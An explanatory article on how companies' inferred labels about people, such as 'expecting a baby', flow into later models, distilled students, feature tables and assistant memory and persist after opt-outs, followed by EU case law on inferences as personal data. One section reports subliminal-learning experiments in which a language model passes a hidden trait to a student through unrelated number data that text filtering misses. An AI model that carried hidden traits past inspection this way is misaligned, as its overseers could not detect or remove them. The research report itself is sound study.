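# Inferences about people that feed later AI models and outlast opt-outs

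## How a guess about a person becomes another model's input

Companies use statistical models or rules to guess things about people that those people have not told them, such as their income, health or political leanings, or whether they are expecting a baby. Each guess is called an inference or inferred label, and a typical one is "likely homeowner". A company can store an inference, sell it, and use it to build or run another model. The inference often stays in use after the person has asked the company to stop using their data.

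In September 2026, a set of files from Acxiom, a large data broker in Arkansas, showed in unusual detail what such a company predicts about people. Data brokers sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, had encouraged people to request their files from brokers under new state privacy laws, and it shared the results with two newsrooms, CalMatters and The Markup. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) reports that Acxiom had made predictions in more than 3,000 categories across the files the reporters reviewed. These included the ages and genders of a person's children, "alcohol usage", the chance of getting a mammogram, and the likelihood, from 1 to 100, of looking to buy a Tesla Cybertruck.

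Brokers typically cannot see anyone's bank account or medical records. They estimate a person's earnings and savings from their address, past purchases and the worth of similar consumers, according to The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026).

The files also listed more than 100 companies that had bought the data, because laws in states such as Minnesota and Oregon require brokers to disclose their buyers. The buyers included the insurers GEICO and State Farm, as well as Citi, JPMorgan Chase and Janssen Pharmaceuticals. Consumer Reports' own membership arm uses broker data, some of it from Acxiom, to estimate who might join.

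Tracey Reed, a nonprofit worker in Oregon, received 58 pages about her income, jobs, education, shopping and charitable giving. She told The Markup that much of it was wrong. The project cannot give an error rate for Acxiom's predictions, because Reed was judging only her own file and the people who requested files were volunteers. It does show that Acxiom sells many kinds of predictions, and who buys them.

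### Maya's label

Suppose a customer named Maya joins a retailer's loyalty scheme in March and buys folic acid tablets, ginger tea and a maternity pillow over the next six weeks. The retailer stores each purchase as a row in a table, with the date, product, price and her loyalty number. For scale, the cosmetics chain Ulta Beauty has more than 46 million loyalty members, who account for about 95% of its sales, according to the PYMNTS trade article *Loyalty Data Is Now AI’s Favorite Currency*.

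The retailer then runs Maya's purchases through a model it built earlier using customers who had set up a baby registry. The model learned which purchases were common among those customers and rare among everyone else. It gives Maya a score of 0.87. The retailer labels anyone above 0.80 "expecting a baby," so Maya gets the label, although she has told the retailer nothing about a pregnancy. Her purchase records would look the same if she had been shopping for her sister.

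The label goes into its own field in Maya's customer profile, so the retailer could delete every receipt and still use the label to send her advertisements for prams. Acxiom similarly keeps purchase records separate from its inferences. Its *U.S. Data Product Privacy Notices*, in force since 1 June 2026, state that it collects identifiable purchases down to the individual product for internal uses such as "creating modeled audiences". It gives others purchase information by broad category, such as clothing or electronics, along with its inferences. Acxiom also states that it keeps data for as long as they are useful in its products, whether directly or "in order to derive other variables", so it can use one inference to produce another.

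In May the retailer sells an insurer a list of the customers with the label. Companies commonly sell such lists. Acxiom (2024) offered clients a "New Parents" list of about 5 million people in its data catalogue, along with thousands of ready-made scores for how likely a person is to buy, move house or switch insurer. The Markup's *From Heavy Purchasers of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression Prone* (2023) describes 650,000 audience segments that reporters found in a database on the website of Xandr, Microsoft's advertising platform, including one for heavy purchasers of pregnancy tests.

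In June the insurer trains a model to predict which customers are about to have a child, because new parents often buy life cover. It matches the retailer's list against 200,000 of its own customers and finds that 6,000 of them, including Maya, carry the label. The model learns to predict the label from data the insurer already has on all 200,000: age, postcode, a recent change of address, and a question about adding someone to a policy. The insurer's model is a downstream model, meaning a later model that takes an inference as a training label or an input, and the retailer's model, which made the inference, is the upstream model.

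The finished model scores Maya. It also scores people who have never shopped at the retailer, including a woman who shares Maya's age band and postcode and asked the insurer the same question. The insurer sends both of them an offer, and Maya opts out in July.

The insurer's steps are the hardest to observe in real life. The Acxiom files list the buyers, but the buyers do not publish how they used the data. Acxiom publicly tells clients that its attributes can feed their machine learning models, and it reserves the right to use its data to train, calibrate and improve its own AI models. It also states that these products are for marketing, and that it does no profiling in support of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Maya's insurer stays within that limit because it uses the score to choose who receives an offer, not to set premiums.

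TIME magazine reported in November 2026 that AI is making consumer data more valuable to businesses. In *How AI Is Changing What Companies Know About Their Customers* (Friess, 2026), Callie Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, explains that sorting data on this scale used to take a large staff, a lot of time and a system for deciding what to look for, and that AI removes those limits. Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026) reported that generative AI firms were among the buyers when California published details of more than 500 registered data brokers in March 2026.

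### Provided, observed, derived and inferred data

Maya's profile holds several kinds of data, and they differ in how far she or anyone else could check them. In 2014 an expert roundtable at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, considered a scheme that sorts personal data (information relating to an identifiable person) by where they came from. Matsumi (2025), in *The Concept of Generated Personal Data*, sets out its four categories:

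- **Provided data** come from an action that a person takes knowingly. Maya typed her email address and date of birth into the loyalty form.
- **Observed data** come from someone else recording what a person does. The till recorded that she bought folic acid.
- **Derived data** come from other data by simple, mechanical reasoning or basic arithmetic. The retailer divides the number of items Maya bought by her number of visits and gets 3.2 items a visit.
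- **Inferred data** come from probability. An analyst finds correlations across many people and uses them to predict something about one of them. "Expecting a baby" is inferred, and so are a credit risk score and an estimate of life expectancy.

Provided and observed data together make up the source data, the records that a person gave or left behind. Anyone with Maya's receipts can recompute the 3.2, but the receipts alone aren't enough to recompute her label, which also depends on the purchases of thousands of other customers and on a cut-off that the retailer picked. With a cut-off of 0.90 instead of 0.80, the same receipts would have produced no label.

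The same fact can fall into different categories at different companies. Maya's age is provided data at the retailer because she gave her date of birth there. A broker without that date has to estimate her age, and one of the files The Markup describes contained six different guesses at a single person's age. Whether the law treats a guess as the person's own data, as it does the date she typed in, is a separate question.

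### Training label or input

An inference can enter a later model as a training label or as an input when the model is used. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants the inference removed.

A training label is the answer that a model learns to give. Suppose the insurer uses logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. It holds one number, a weight, for each feature of a customer, and it combines the weights of the features that a customer has into a probability *p*. During training the insurer's software goes through the customers one at a time, compares *p* with the label *y* (1 for "expecting a baby", 0 otherwise), and adjusts every weight *w* by the rule

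*w* ← *w* + η(*y* − *p*)*x*

where *x* is 1 if the customer has the feature and 0 if not, and η is a small step size. Say the half-trained model gives Maya a probability of 0.30. Her label is 1, so the gap is 0.70, and the weights for her age band, her postcode and her policy question each rise by 0.70η. Had her label been 0, the gap would have been −0.30 and the same weights would have fallen.

The software then moves on to the next customer. When training ends, each weight is the sum of many such adjustments, none of which is labelled as Maya's. If the insurer deletes her row from the training table, the weights don't change, and they still raise the score of the stranger who shares her postcode. To remove her adjustment, the insurer has to retrain the model without her or approximate the result. Her row is one of 200,000 and changes the weights very little, but the insurer's model can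 identify expectant parents only because of the retailer's 6,000 labels taken together.

The insurer also has a second model, which predicts who will accept an offer of life cover and uses the label as an input. Each time the model runs, the software looks up the "expecting a baby" field in the customer's profile. If the insurer empties Maya's field on Monday, the score it computes on Tuesday no longer depends on the label. Acxiom sells a similar real-time lookup, in which a client sends a person's name or contact details and gets back a bundle of attributes. AI shopping assistants are a newer example. PYMNTS reports that Ulta's loyalty data feed the company's own assistant, and that Sephora's app inside ChatGPT lets customers use their loyalty profiles in conversation. The report discusses loyalty data in general and does not mention inferred labels, but a label stored in the same profile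 could reach the assistant in the same way.

Emptying the field does not delete the scores that the insurer computed before Monday, which are also inferences and may sit in other tables. The two routes can also overlap. If the insurer trained its second model on past customers and their "expecting a baby" fields were among the inputs, those fields helped to set the model's weights. Clearing Maya's field then ends the look-up but leaves the weights unchanged.

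### What Maya could ask for

People use "opting out" loosely for several different things. The table gives the narrower meanings, with what each would do to Maya's label.

| Term | Meaning | Effect on Maya's label |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | A request to stop a use of one's data from now on, often its sale or its use in targeted advertising | The retailer stops selling the label. Its own copy and the insurer's copy stay. |
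| Objection | A demand that a company stop a use which it justifies by its own interests and not by the person's permission | The retailer stops that use, unless it can show a strong enough reason to continue. |
| Withdrawal of consent | Taking back a permission given earlier | If the retailer relied on Maya's permission, it stops labelling her from that day. The sale in May has already happened. |
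| Deletion request | A request to erase data that a company already holds | If the request covers inferences, the company that receives it erases the label from its database. The insurer's model stays as it was. |
| Machine unlearning | A technical change to a trained model, so that it behaves as it would have without certain data | The label's effect on the insurer's model goes. The label itself stays in both databases. |

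Maya can make the first four requests herself. Only someone with access to the model can do the unlearning, and she would first have to know that the insurer's model exists. Each request also goes to only one company. If she writes to the retailer, it doesn't have to tell the insurer unless a law or contract requires it.

Acxiom handles opt-outs separately from deletion, which it offers to people in every US state. On the opt-out form for its Indian business, *Data Privacy and Opt-Out*, Acxiom warns that the request does not remove data marketers may already have received. The company also treats correction requests as deletion requests, so a person who finds a wrong guess in their file cannot have it corrected.

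Few people find the guesses made about them. Californians sent Acxiom 127,373 opt-outs and 116,068 deletion requests in 2025, but only 329 requests to see what it held. A third of data brokers failed to fulfil the access requests made to them, according to Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data*.

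## Where an inference remains after the person opts out

Suppose Maya opts out in July and then asks the retailer to delete her data, and the retailer erases both her receipts and the "expecting a baby" field. The label and its effects can still remain in several places, most of them outside the retailer's database.

### The chain from receipts to later models

The label's route looks like this:

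*S* → *U* → *L* → *D* → *D′*

*S* is Maya's source data (her receipts), *U* is the retailer's upstream model, *L* is the label, and *D* is the insurer's downstream model. *D′* is a student, a smaller model that the insurer trains on the outputs of *D* so that it can run inside a phone app. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation, and the model that supplies the outputs is the teacher. Three computations link the chain:

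- *L* = *U*(*S*). The retailer runs its model on Maya's receipts.
- *D* = train(*X*, *L*₁ … *L*ₙ). The insurer trains its model on its own records *X* and the labels of all *n* = 200,000 customers.
- *D′* = train(*Z*, *D*(*Z*)). The insurer scores a group of customers *Z* with *D* and trains the student to reproduce the scores.

A company ran each computation once and saved the result. Deleting the input later does not change the saved result, so the retailer's deletion removes only the data at the start of the chain.

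| Item | Holder | After the retailer erases Maya's receipts and label |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts, *S* | Retailer | Gone |
| Upstream model, *U* | Retailer | Unchanged. It learned from other customers, who had set up baby registries. |
| Label, *L* | Retailer | Gone |
| Purchased copy of *L* | Insurer | Remains until the insurer deletes it |
| Downstream model, *D* | Insurer | Unchanged |
| Student, *D′* | Insurer | Unchanged |

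### Copies at other companies

Companies can delete data from their own databases fairly quickly. Acxiom fulfilled all but 16 of the deletion requests it received from Californians in 2025, with a median time of eight days. But its privacy notice describes no way to recall data that clients have already licensed. The notice also lists other data brokers as both suppliers and buyers, so one broker's inference could end up in another's product and be sold again.

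California law requires a business to pass a deletion request on to everyone to whom it sold the information, unless this "proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort" (quoted in Tobin, 2026, in *The Fine Print*, a column on the blog of the privacy company Sirveil). If the rule covers Maya's label, a Californian retailer would have to tell the insurer to delete it. Tobin objects that people aren't told who the buyers are, so they can't check whether the notice was sent. The buyer lists that Minnesota and Oregon require would help them check.

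California also runs a platform that sends one request to more than 600 registered brokers, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)*. The request would not reach Maya's retailer or insurer if they aren't registered as brokers, and companies that deal directly with their customers generally aren't.

Some copies go abroad. *The 33 Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors*, by the advocacy group EPIC, lists the brokers that told California they had sold or shared data in 2025 with actors in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A Californian regulator would find it hard to make these recipients delete anything.

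### Saved training sets

Companies often save their training tables so they can retrain a model or investigate a mistake later. If the insurer clears Maya's field in its customer database, the saved table still contains the old value.

Engineers sometimes keep an old copy of a model's output on purpose. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on Google's experience of running machine learning products, warns that a model becomes fragile when it takes inputs from another model that its owners update at will. Even an improvement to the first model can do harm, because the later model may have adapted to the earlier errors. A common remedy is to freeze a copy of the input and use it until engineers have checked the new version. The paper lists the risk that the copy goes stale as a drawback. If Maya's label were frozen this way, the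 copy would also preserve a value she had asked someone to erase.

Companies' training tables are private, so the best-measured examples of this problem come from public research datasets. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines what happened to two datasets after their creators withdrew them in April 2019: MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of face photographs, and DukeMTMC, a set of video recorded on Duke University's campus. Critics had objected to how the creators collected the images and how others used them.

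The team listed the known derivatives of each dataset: edited copies, relabeled copies, and models already trained on the images. It then collected the papers that cited the datasets or their derivatives and read about a fifth of them. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the sample is representative, the totals for 2020, the year after the datasets were withdrawn, are roughly 270 and 365 uses. The team regards its counts as lower bounds because it had no systematic way to find every derivative. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan had counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal.

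The team found no remaining source for the original DukeMTMC files, but two derived datasets containing its images were still online. MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two file-sharing and archive sites, and five derived datasets also contained its images. Twenty code repositories offered face recognition models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. These models consist of weights, so anyone could use one to recognise faces without downloading the dataset's photographs.

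A dataset's licence terms were often dropped when models were trained on it. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M, but of the 21 model repositories that the team identified, only three repeated that restriction and 18 used commercial licences. One forum user quoted in the study said people assume data licences do not apply to models because it "would be extremely inconvenient if they did". An opt-out is also a condition attached to data, so it could be lost between dataset and model too.

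Of the 41 derivatives of the two withdrawn datasets and a third dataset that stayed available, seven added new labels to the people pictured. Four recorded gender, three recorded race or ethnicity, and two recorded other attributes such as "attractiveness". The original creators did not control the files containing these labels.

These numbers are weaker evidence about commercial data than they seem, because researchers had downloaded the datasets freely and nobody had clearly told them to stop. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". An insurer that receives a deletion notice under a contract or a law has more reason to act. Still, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) raises similar doubts about Tiny Images, an image dataset that its creators withdrew after an audit found offensive labels. It argues that managing a dataset takes continued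 work from its creators and users.

### Feature tables, embeddings and undeclared consumers

Large companies often keep prepared facts about each customer in shared feature tables that many models can read. Some of the entries are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to summarise a person or an item for use by other models.

The retailer might summarise Maya's purchases as a list of 64 numbers, none of which means anything alone. Customers who buy similar things get similar lists. Another team could use the lists to train a small model that finds expectant parents, without reading the label field. If the retailer erases Maya's receipts and label but keeps her 64 numbers, that model can still identify her as an expectant parent.

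The retailer may not know that the small model exists. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that take another model's predictions as inputs, either at runtime or from files and logs, without telling anyone. They say that engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is most convenient unless something prevents it. A team responding to Maya's request would check the systems on its list and miss the undeclared ones.

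Sculley and colleagues describe two related patterns that make deletion harder:

- **Correction cascades.** A team needs a slightly different prediction, so it trains a new model that takes the old model's output and learns a small correction. Others may build further corrections on top. At the retailer, a "buying for a newborn" score might start from the "expecting a baby" score and later feed a "buying for a toddler" score.
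- **Legacy features.** A model keeps reading an old column after better data have made it redundant. Engineers can find such columns by leaving out one input at a time and measuring whether the predictions get worse.

The label can also produce new source data. If it leads the retailer to show Maya an advertisement for prams and she clicks, the advertising company may record the click as observed data. The click is not part of the retailer's label field, and it might support a new guess that she is expecting. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which two systems influence each other through the behaviour of the people who use them, and warn that it can occur between completely separate systems.

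The 2015 paper reports engineers' experience and gives no count of undeclared consumers. It recommends restricting access to a model's output and annotating every data source so that software can trace what depends on it.

Acxiom's attributes can feed models at many other companies, but its notice does not say how many client models have used a particular attribute.

### Weights and students

Deleting the purchased list and the saved training table would not change the weights of the insurer's model. Removing names from data before training can make it harder to trace a person's effect on a model. Acxiom collects deidentified information, which it promises not to link back to people, and uses it to build marketing models. A deletion request from Maya would contain her name and address, which would match nothing in such a dataset even if one of its rows described her.

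In distillation, the student *D′* learns to reproduce the scores of *D* without ever receiving the retailer's label. If the insurer trains it on *D*'s scores for 500,000 people, the student learns that a certain age band, postcode and policy question together produce a high score. Even if the insurer then deleted *D*, the student would still give a high score to Maya and to the stranger who shares her details.

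The student learns this from scores that are explicitly about pregnancy, so anyone who examined its training data would see that they concern pregnancy. Some experiments with language models have found influence that is much harder to see.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student could acquire a trait from a teacher through data that did not mention the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

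1. The researchers instruct a language model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train another copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask this student to name its favourite animal and compare its answers with those of the untrained copy.

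The student sometimes names cats far more often. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with public weights.

One explanation is that the instruction slightly shifts which numbers the teacher produces. A student with the same starting weights then moves in a similar direction as it learns to reproduce them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful or accidental. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Google's Gemma and 1.3 in Meta's Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if the link were meaningful. They also point to earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data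 destroys the signal.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises evidence that the effect depends on a few "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different text. Leaving these out of training mostly removes the transfer.

Nief and colleagues found that the training method matters too. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on whose size is set by its rank. Before training, a Qwen student mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time when asked for its favourite animal. After training, the rate was 50.4% at rank 32, but only 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. Removing the model's standard opening instruction at test time cut the rank-32 rate to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA settings and context.

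Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found the effect under conditions where others had not. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, they obtained transfer while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a very small language model. They also trained students from different starting models and counted those that favoured the target animal more than every comparison student did. The table gives the median rise among those students, in percentage points.

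| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was possible but usually much weaker. To test what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number appeared. In Pythia, 40–92% of the transfer survived, compared with 5–36% in OLMo, so scrambling the data does not reliably remove the signal.

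Other experiments from October 2026 tested more than favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on unrelated data reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, against 27.3% for the starting model. Students scored below their teachers in every case, and one task needed the teacher's full probabilities as well as its written output. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) passed a trait to a student through a judge model's scores alone, but did not establish transfer in many of the combinations tested. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes gains a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for the original trait could miss the transfer.

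These experiments concern the general tendencies and skills of language models. They do not test whether a fact about one person, such as Maya's label, can pass through unrelated data. But they matter if a company tries to remove an inference's influence by filtering text. Suppose the insurer's customer-service model has learned to treat people from certain postcodes as expectant parents. The insurer could delete every mention of babies from that model's output and train a new copy of the same base model on the rest. The new copy might still pick up some of the tendency, and checking the text for mentions of babies would not rule that out.

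### Assistants with memory

AI assistants that remember past conversations can make inferences directly from what a person types. Seki (2026), in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, asked 15 paying ChatGPT users in Japan to have the assistant profile them. The users prompted it for 18 attributes, including age, income and personality, and asked it to separate facts they had stated from its own inferences. They then rated each answer for accuracy from 1 to 6.

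Participants gave 72% of the inferences from the GPT-5.2 Thinking model a 5 or 6. The model offered inferences more readily than facts. It inferred something about all 15 people's personalities but reported relevant facts for only eight of them. On family composition, the category closest to Maya's label, it made a guess for 11 people, and five of them rated the guess 5 or 6. The percentages are rough because the sample is tiny and people judged their own profiles. Newer models have also since replaced GPT-5.2. The study still shows that a chat assistant can produce a broad profile on request.

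Seki notes that OpenAI has not fully disclosed how ChatGPT's memory works or how long it keeps information. The effect of deleting a chat depends on those details. Suppose Maya asks an assistant about morning sickness and later deletes the conversation. If the assistant had saved "may be pregnant" as a separate memory, deleting the conversation would not by itself remove it. If it had saved nothing, it could still make the same guess from another chat in which she asked about maternity leave. And if the provider had already trained a model on the conversation, deleting it would not change the model's weights.

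An age estimate can outlast a chat in the same way. In Seki's study, GPT-5.2 Thinking inferred an age for 10 of the 15 users. A provider might store such an estimate with the account, for example to apply stricter settings to teenagers. If the user then deleted every conversation, the estimate would remain unless the provider deleted or recalculated it.

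## Whether an inference counts as personal data

Most privacy rights apply only to what EU law calls personal data and Californian law calls personal information. If Maya's "expecting a baby" label qualifies, she can ask to see it, dispute it and, within limits, ask the company to erase it. Otherwise, she has none of these rights over it. The label very likely qualifies under both laws in the form the retailer and the insurer hold it. This is less certain when a company removes the names, applies a guess to a whole group, or stores an inference as numbers that nobody can read.

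### The argument from the definition

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under its Article 4(1), personal data means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and a natural person is a human being as opposed to a company. The argument that Maya's label meets this definition runs as follows:

1. The label is information.
2. It relates to Maya, by its content, its purpose or its effect.
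3. The company that holds it can identify Maya.
4. The label is therefore personal data in that company's hands.

A company that rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the premises above. It might object that the label is a guess and could be false, that it describes a type of customer rather than Maya, that it belongs to the company's own analysis, or that the record doesn't include a name. Objecting that Maya never supplied the label would not help, because the definition does not depend on where information comes from.

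### A guess is information, even a wrong one

The retailer's model gave Maya a score of 0.87, but she may have been shopping for her sister. The retailer could argue that a statement that may be false is not information about her.

In 2007 the EU's national privacy regulators, who then met as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote in an opinion that information need not be true or proven to count as personal data. The law already gave people a right to correct inaccurate data, and that right would have no purpose if only accurate data counted. Several of the opinion's examples are predictions or judgements, such as a bank's view that a man is a reliable borrower and an insurer's view that he is unlikely to die soon.

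The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, also reads the words "any information" broadly. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), it repeated that the words can cover subjective information, including opinions and assessments, as long as the information relates to the person.

### Content, purpose or effect

The 2007 opinion also set out three ways in which information can relate to someone, and the Court of Justice later adopted them in slightly different words:

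- **Content.** The information is about the person, as a medical test result is about the patient.
- **Purpose.** Someone uses the information, or is likely to, in order to evaluate the person, treat them in a certain way or influence what they do.
- **Effect.** Using the information is likely to have an impact on the person's rights or interests.

Any one of these is enough. The regulators gave the example of a taxi company that tracks its cars by satellite so that it can send the nearest one to each customer. The company records the cars' positions to save fuel and time. But the records also show how each driver works, which can affect the driver, so the regulators treated them as the drivers' personal data too.

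Maya's label relates to her in all three ways. It is a statement about her, the retailer uses it to choose which advertisements she sees, and the insurer's copy helped bring her an offer of life cover.

The retailer might still say that the label is its own analysis and so belongs to the company, not to Maya. *YS and Others*, a 2014 judgment of the Court of Justice, gives this objection some support. Applicants for Dutch residence permits had asked to see the "minute", an internal note in which an official recorded their details and explained how the law applied to them. The Court held that the details, such as name, nationality and religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis in itself was not. The analysis showed how the authority had understood and applied the law, and an applicant could not check its accuracy and have it corrected, as they could with a date of birth.

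Three years later the Court reached a different result in *Nowak*. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the professional body that ran it for his marked script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. The comments recorded the examiner's assessment of his performance and could have consequences for him. They were also the examiner's personal data, because one statement can relate to two people.

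Maya's label looks much more like the examiner's comment than the official's legal analysis, because it is a judgement about a person, not about the meaning of a law. The retailer's rule that anyone scoring above 0.80 gets the label is closer to the analysis in *YS*, because it is not about Maya until someone applies it to her. An AI assistant's written explanation of the score would be harder to classify if it mixed facts about Maya with general reasoning about how expectant parents shop. The facts would be her personal data, but after *YS* the retailer could argue that the general reasoning is not. Such doubts have led some legal scholars to propose a separate right to reasonable inferences.

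The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) explains that, under the 2025 judgment, regulators need not analyse the purpose or effect of a personal opinion before concluding that it relates to its author, because an opinion expresses its author's thinking. This rule does not apply to Maya, because a model wrote her label. The label relates to her under the three-part test, as the examiner's comments related to Nowak.

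### Sensitive facts that a company can deduce

The GDPR protects some personal data more strictly, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation. Under Article 9, a company may use such data only in listed circumstances, for example when the person has given explicit consent.

The 2022 *OT* judgment (case C-184/20) extended this protection to facts that someone could work out from other data. A Lithuanian law required certain people connected with public bodies to declare their private interests, and the state published parts of the declarations online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner. A reader who sees the names of both partners can often deduce a person's sexual orientation, so the Court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

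Two later judgments apply the rule to situations closer to Maya's. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data, even when the medicines need no prescription and the customer may be buying them for somebody else.

On this reasoning, the label "expecting a baby" is very probably health data, even if the customer was buying for a sister. It is less clear whether the receipts are too. Many shops sell folic acid off the shelf, and no shop could function if every purchase that hints at a health condition needed explicit consent. But this retailer is in a weaker position than an ordinary shop because it ran a model over the receipts to find expectant parents.

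### A record that carries no name

Companies often replace names with codes before they share data. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation if the original holder keeps a key that links the codes to people. The main issue in the 2025 judgment *EDPS v SRB* was whether coded data are still personal data for a company that has no key.

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, rescued the Spanish bank Banco Popular in a process that wiped out the bank's shareholders and some of its creditors. The SRB then invited them to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation, and 2,855 people sent 23,822 comments. It gave each comment a random 33-digit code, filtered out duplicates, and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte, which had carried out a valuation in the case. Only the SRB could connect a code with a name.

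Some of the people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle data, because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS found that the SRB should have told them about Deloitte. The SRB answered that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands. The General Court, a lower court, annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

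The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's ruling but rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data is always personal data because a key exists somewhere. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but they might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor work out who wrote them by other means, such as cross-checking them against other information.

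The Court did not decide whether Deloitte met those conditions, because the complaint did not depend on it. A controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must tell people about likely recipients when it collects their data. The Court therefore judged the SRB's duty from the SRB's own position, before any transfer. The people were identifiable to the SRB, so it should have mentioned Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

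The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court stressed that the same concepts have the same meaning under the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* points out. The ruling therefore also guides private companies.

### What the SRB judgment means for the insurer

Maya's insurer cannot use the ruling to avoid the GDPR, because it matched the retailer's list against its own customers and knows which of them have the label. Removing the names before the sale would not necessarily change this. If the retailer had replaced each email address with a scrambled code, the insurer could have scrambled its own customers' addresses the same way and looked for identical codes. It would then have identified Maya by cross-checking, which is one of the methods of identification the Court said the coding must prevent.

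Suppose the retailer hires a modelling firm to improve its pregnancy predictions. It sends the firm a table with a random code, a label and a list of purchases for each customer, and keeps the key that links the codes to customers. Whether the label counts as personal data can depend on who holds the table.

| Holder | What it has | Is Maya's row personal data for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The row and the key | Yes |
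| Modelling firm | The row, with no key and no other way to find Maya | Probably not |
| Modelling firm with a legal right to obtain the key | The row, and a route to her name | Very probably |
| Insurer that buys the row and can match it to a customer | The row and its own records | Yes |

The legal right to the key matters because, in earlier cases that the Court of Justice of the European Union cited, data that looked impersonal still related to an identifiable person if the holder had legal means of getting the missing information from somebody else. The Court also treats a means of identification as unlikely to be used when the law forbids it or when it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

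The sale in the last row also matters for the modelling firm. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators now meet, had warned that companies could use coding to take data outside the law and then share them freely. The Court answered that data become personal again when their holder passes them to someone who has reasonable means of identifying the people. The data are then personal for the buyer and, indirectly, for the seller.

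In *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, Chiara (2025) finds it awkward that a firm holding data outside the GDPR may still need safeguards to stop its own customers from identifying people, because a single careless transfer could bring the data back under the GDPR. Chiara adds that the Court set no clear standard for how strong the coding must be, so regulators and judges must decide case by case. Coding may not protect a long purchase history well. Few customers will have bought the same items on the same days as Maya, so anyone with another record of her shopping might recognise her row without the key.

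If the row is not personal data for the modelling firm, the firm might in theory reuse it to train algorithms for its own purposes without needing a legal basis under the GDPR, as long as the retailer had told its customers that this could happen. Chiara counters that a contractor acting only on the retailer's behalf should perhaps be judged from the retailer's position, and for the retailer the row is personal data. The Court did not settle this, because the EDPS raised Deloitte's role as a contractor too late. Whether the weights of the trained model can themselves hold personal data is a separate question.

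### The dispute over changing the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into Article 4 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. Chiara quotes the proposed wording, under which information about someone is "not necessarily personal data for every other person or entity" just because one entity can identify them. Whether it is personal data for a given holder would depend on the means of identification that holder is reasonably likely to use.

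The Commission presented the change as following the Court's case law, but one sentence seems to go further than the SRB judgment. Under that sentence, information would not become personal for a holder merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person. Under the judgment, the modelling firm handles personal data when it sells coded rows to the insurer, but the Commission's wording would give it a stronger argument that it never held any.

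Supporters of the amendment wanted the law to recognise that the same data can mean different things to different holders. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recalls that its contributors had urged lawmakers to adopt the amendment for this reason. The Court had reasoned that a company that cannot tell whose data it holds cannot inform those people of anything, which gave supporters part of their argument. Chiara adds that imposing the full set of GDPR duties on such a company would be an unnecessary burden.

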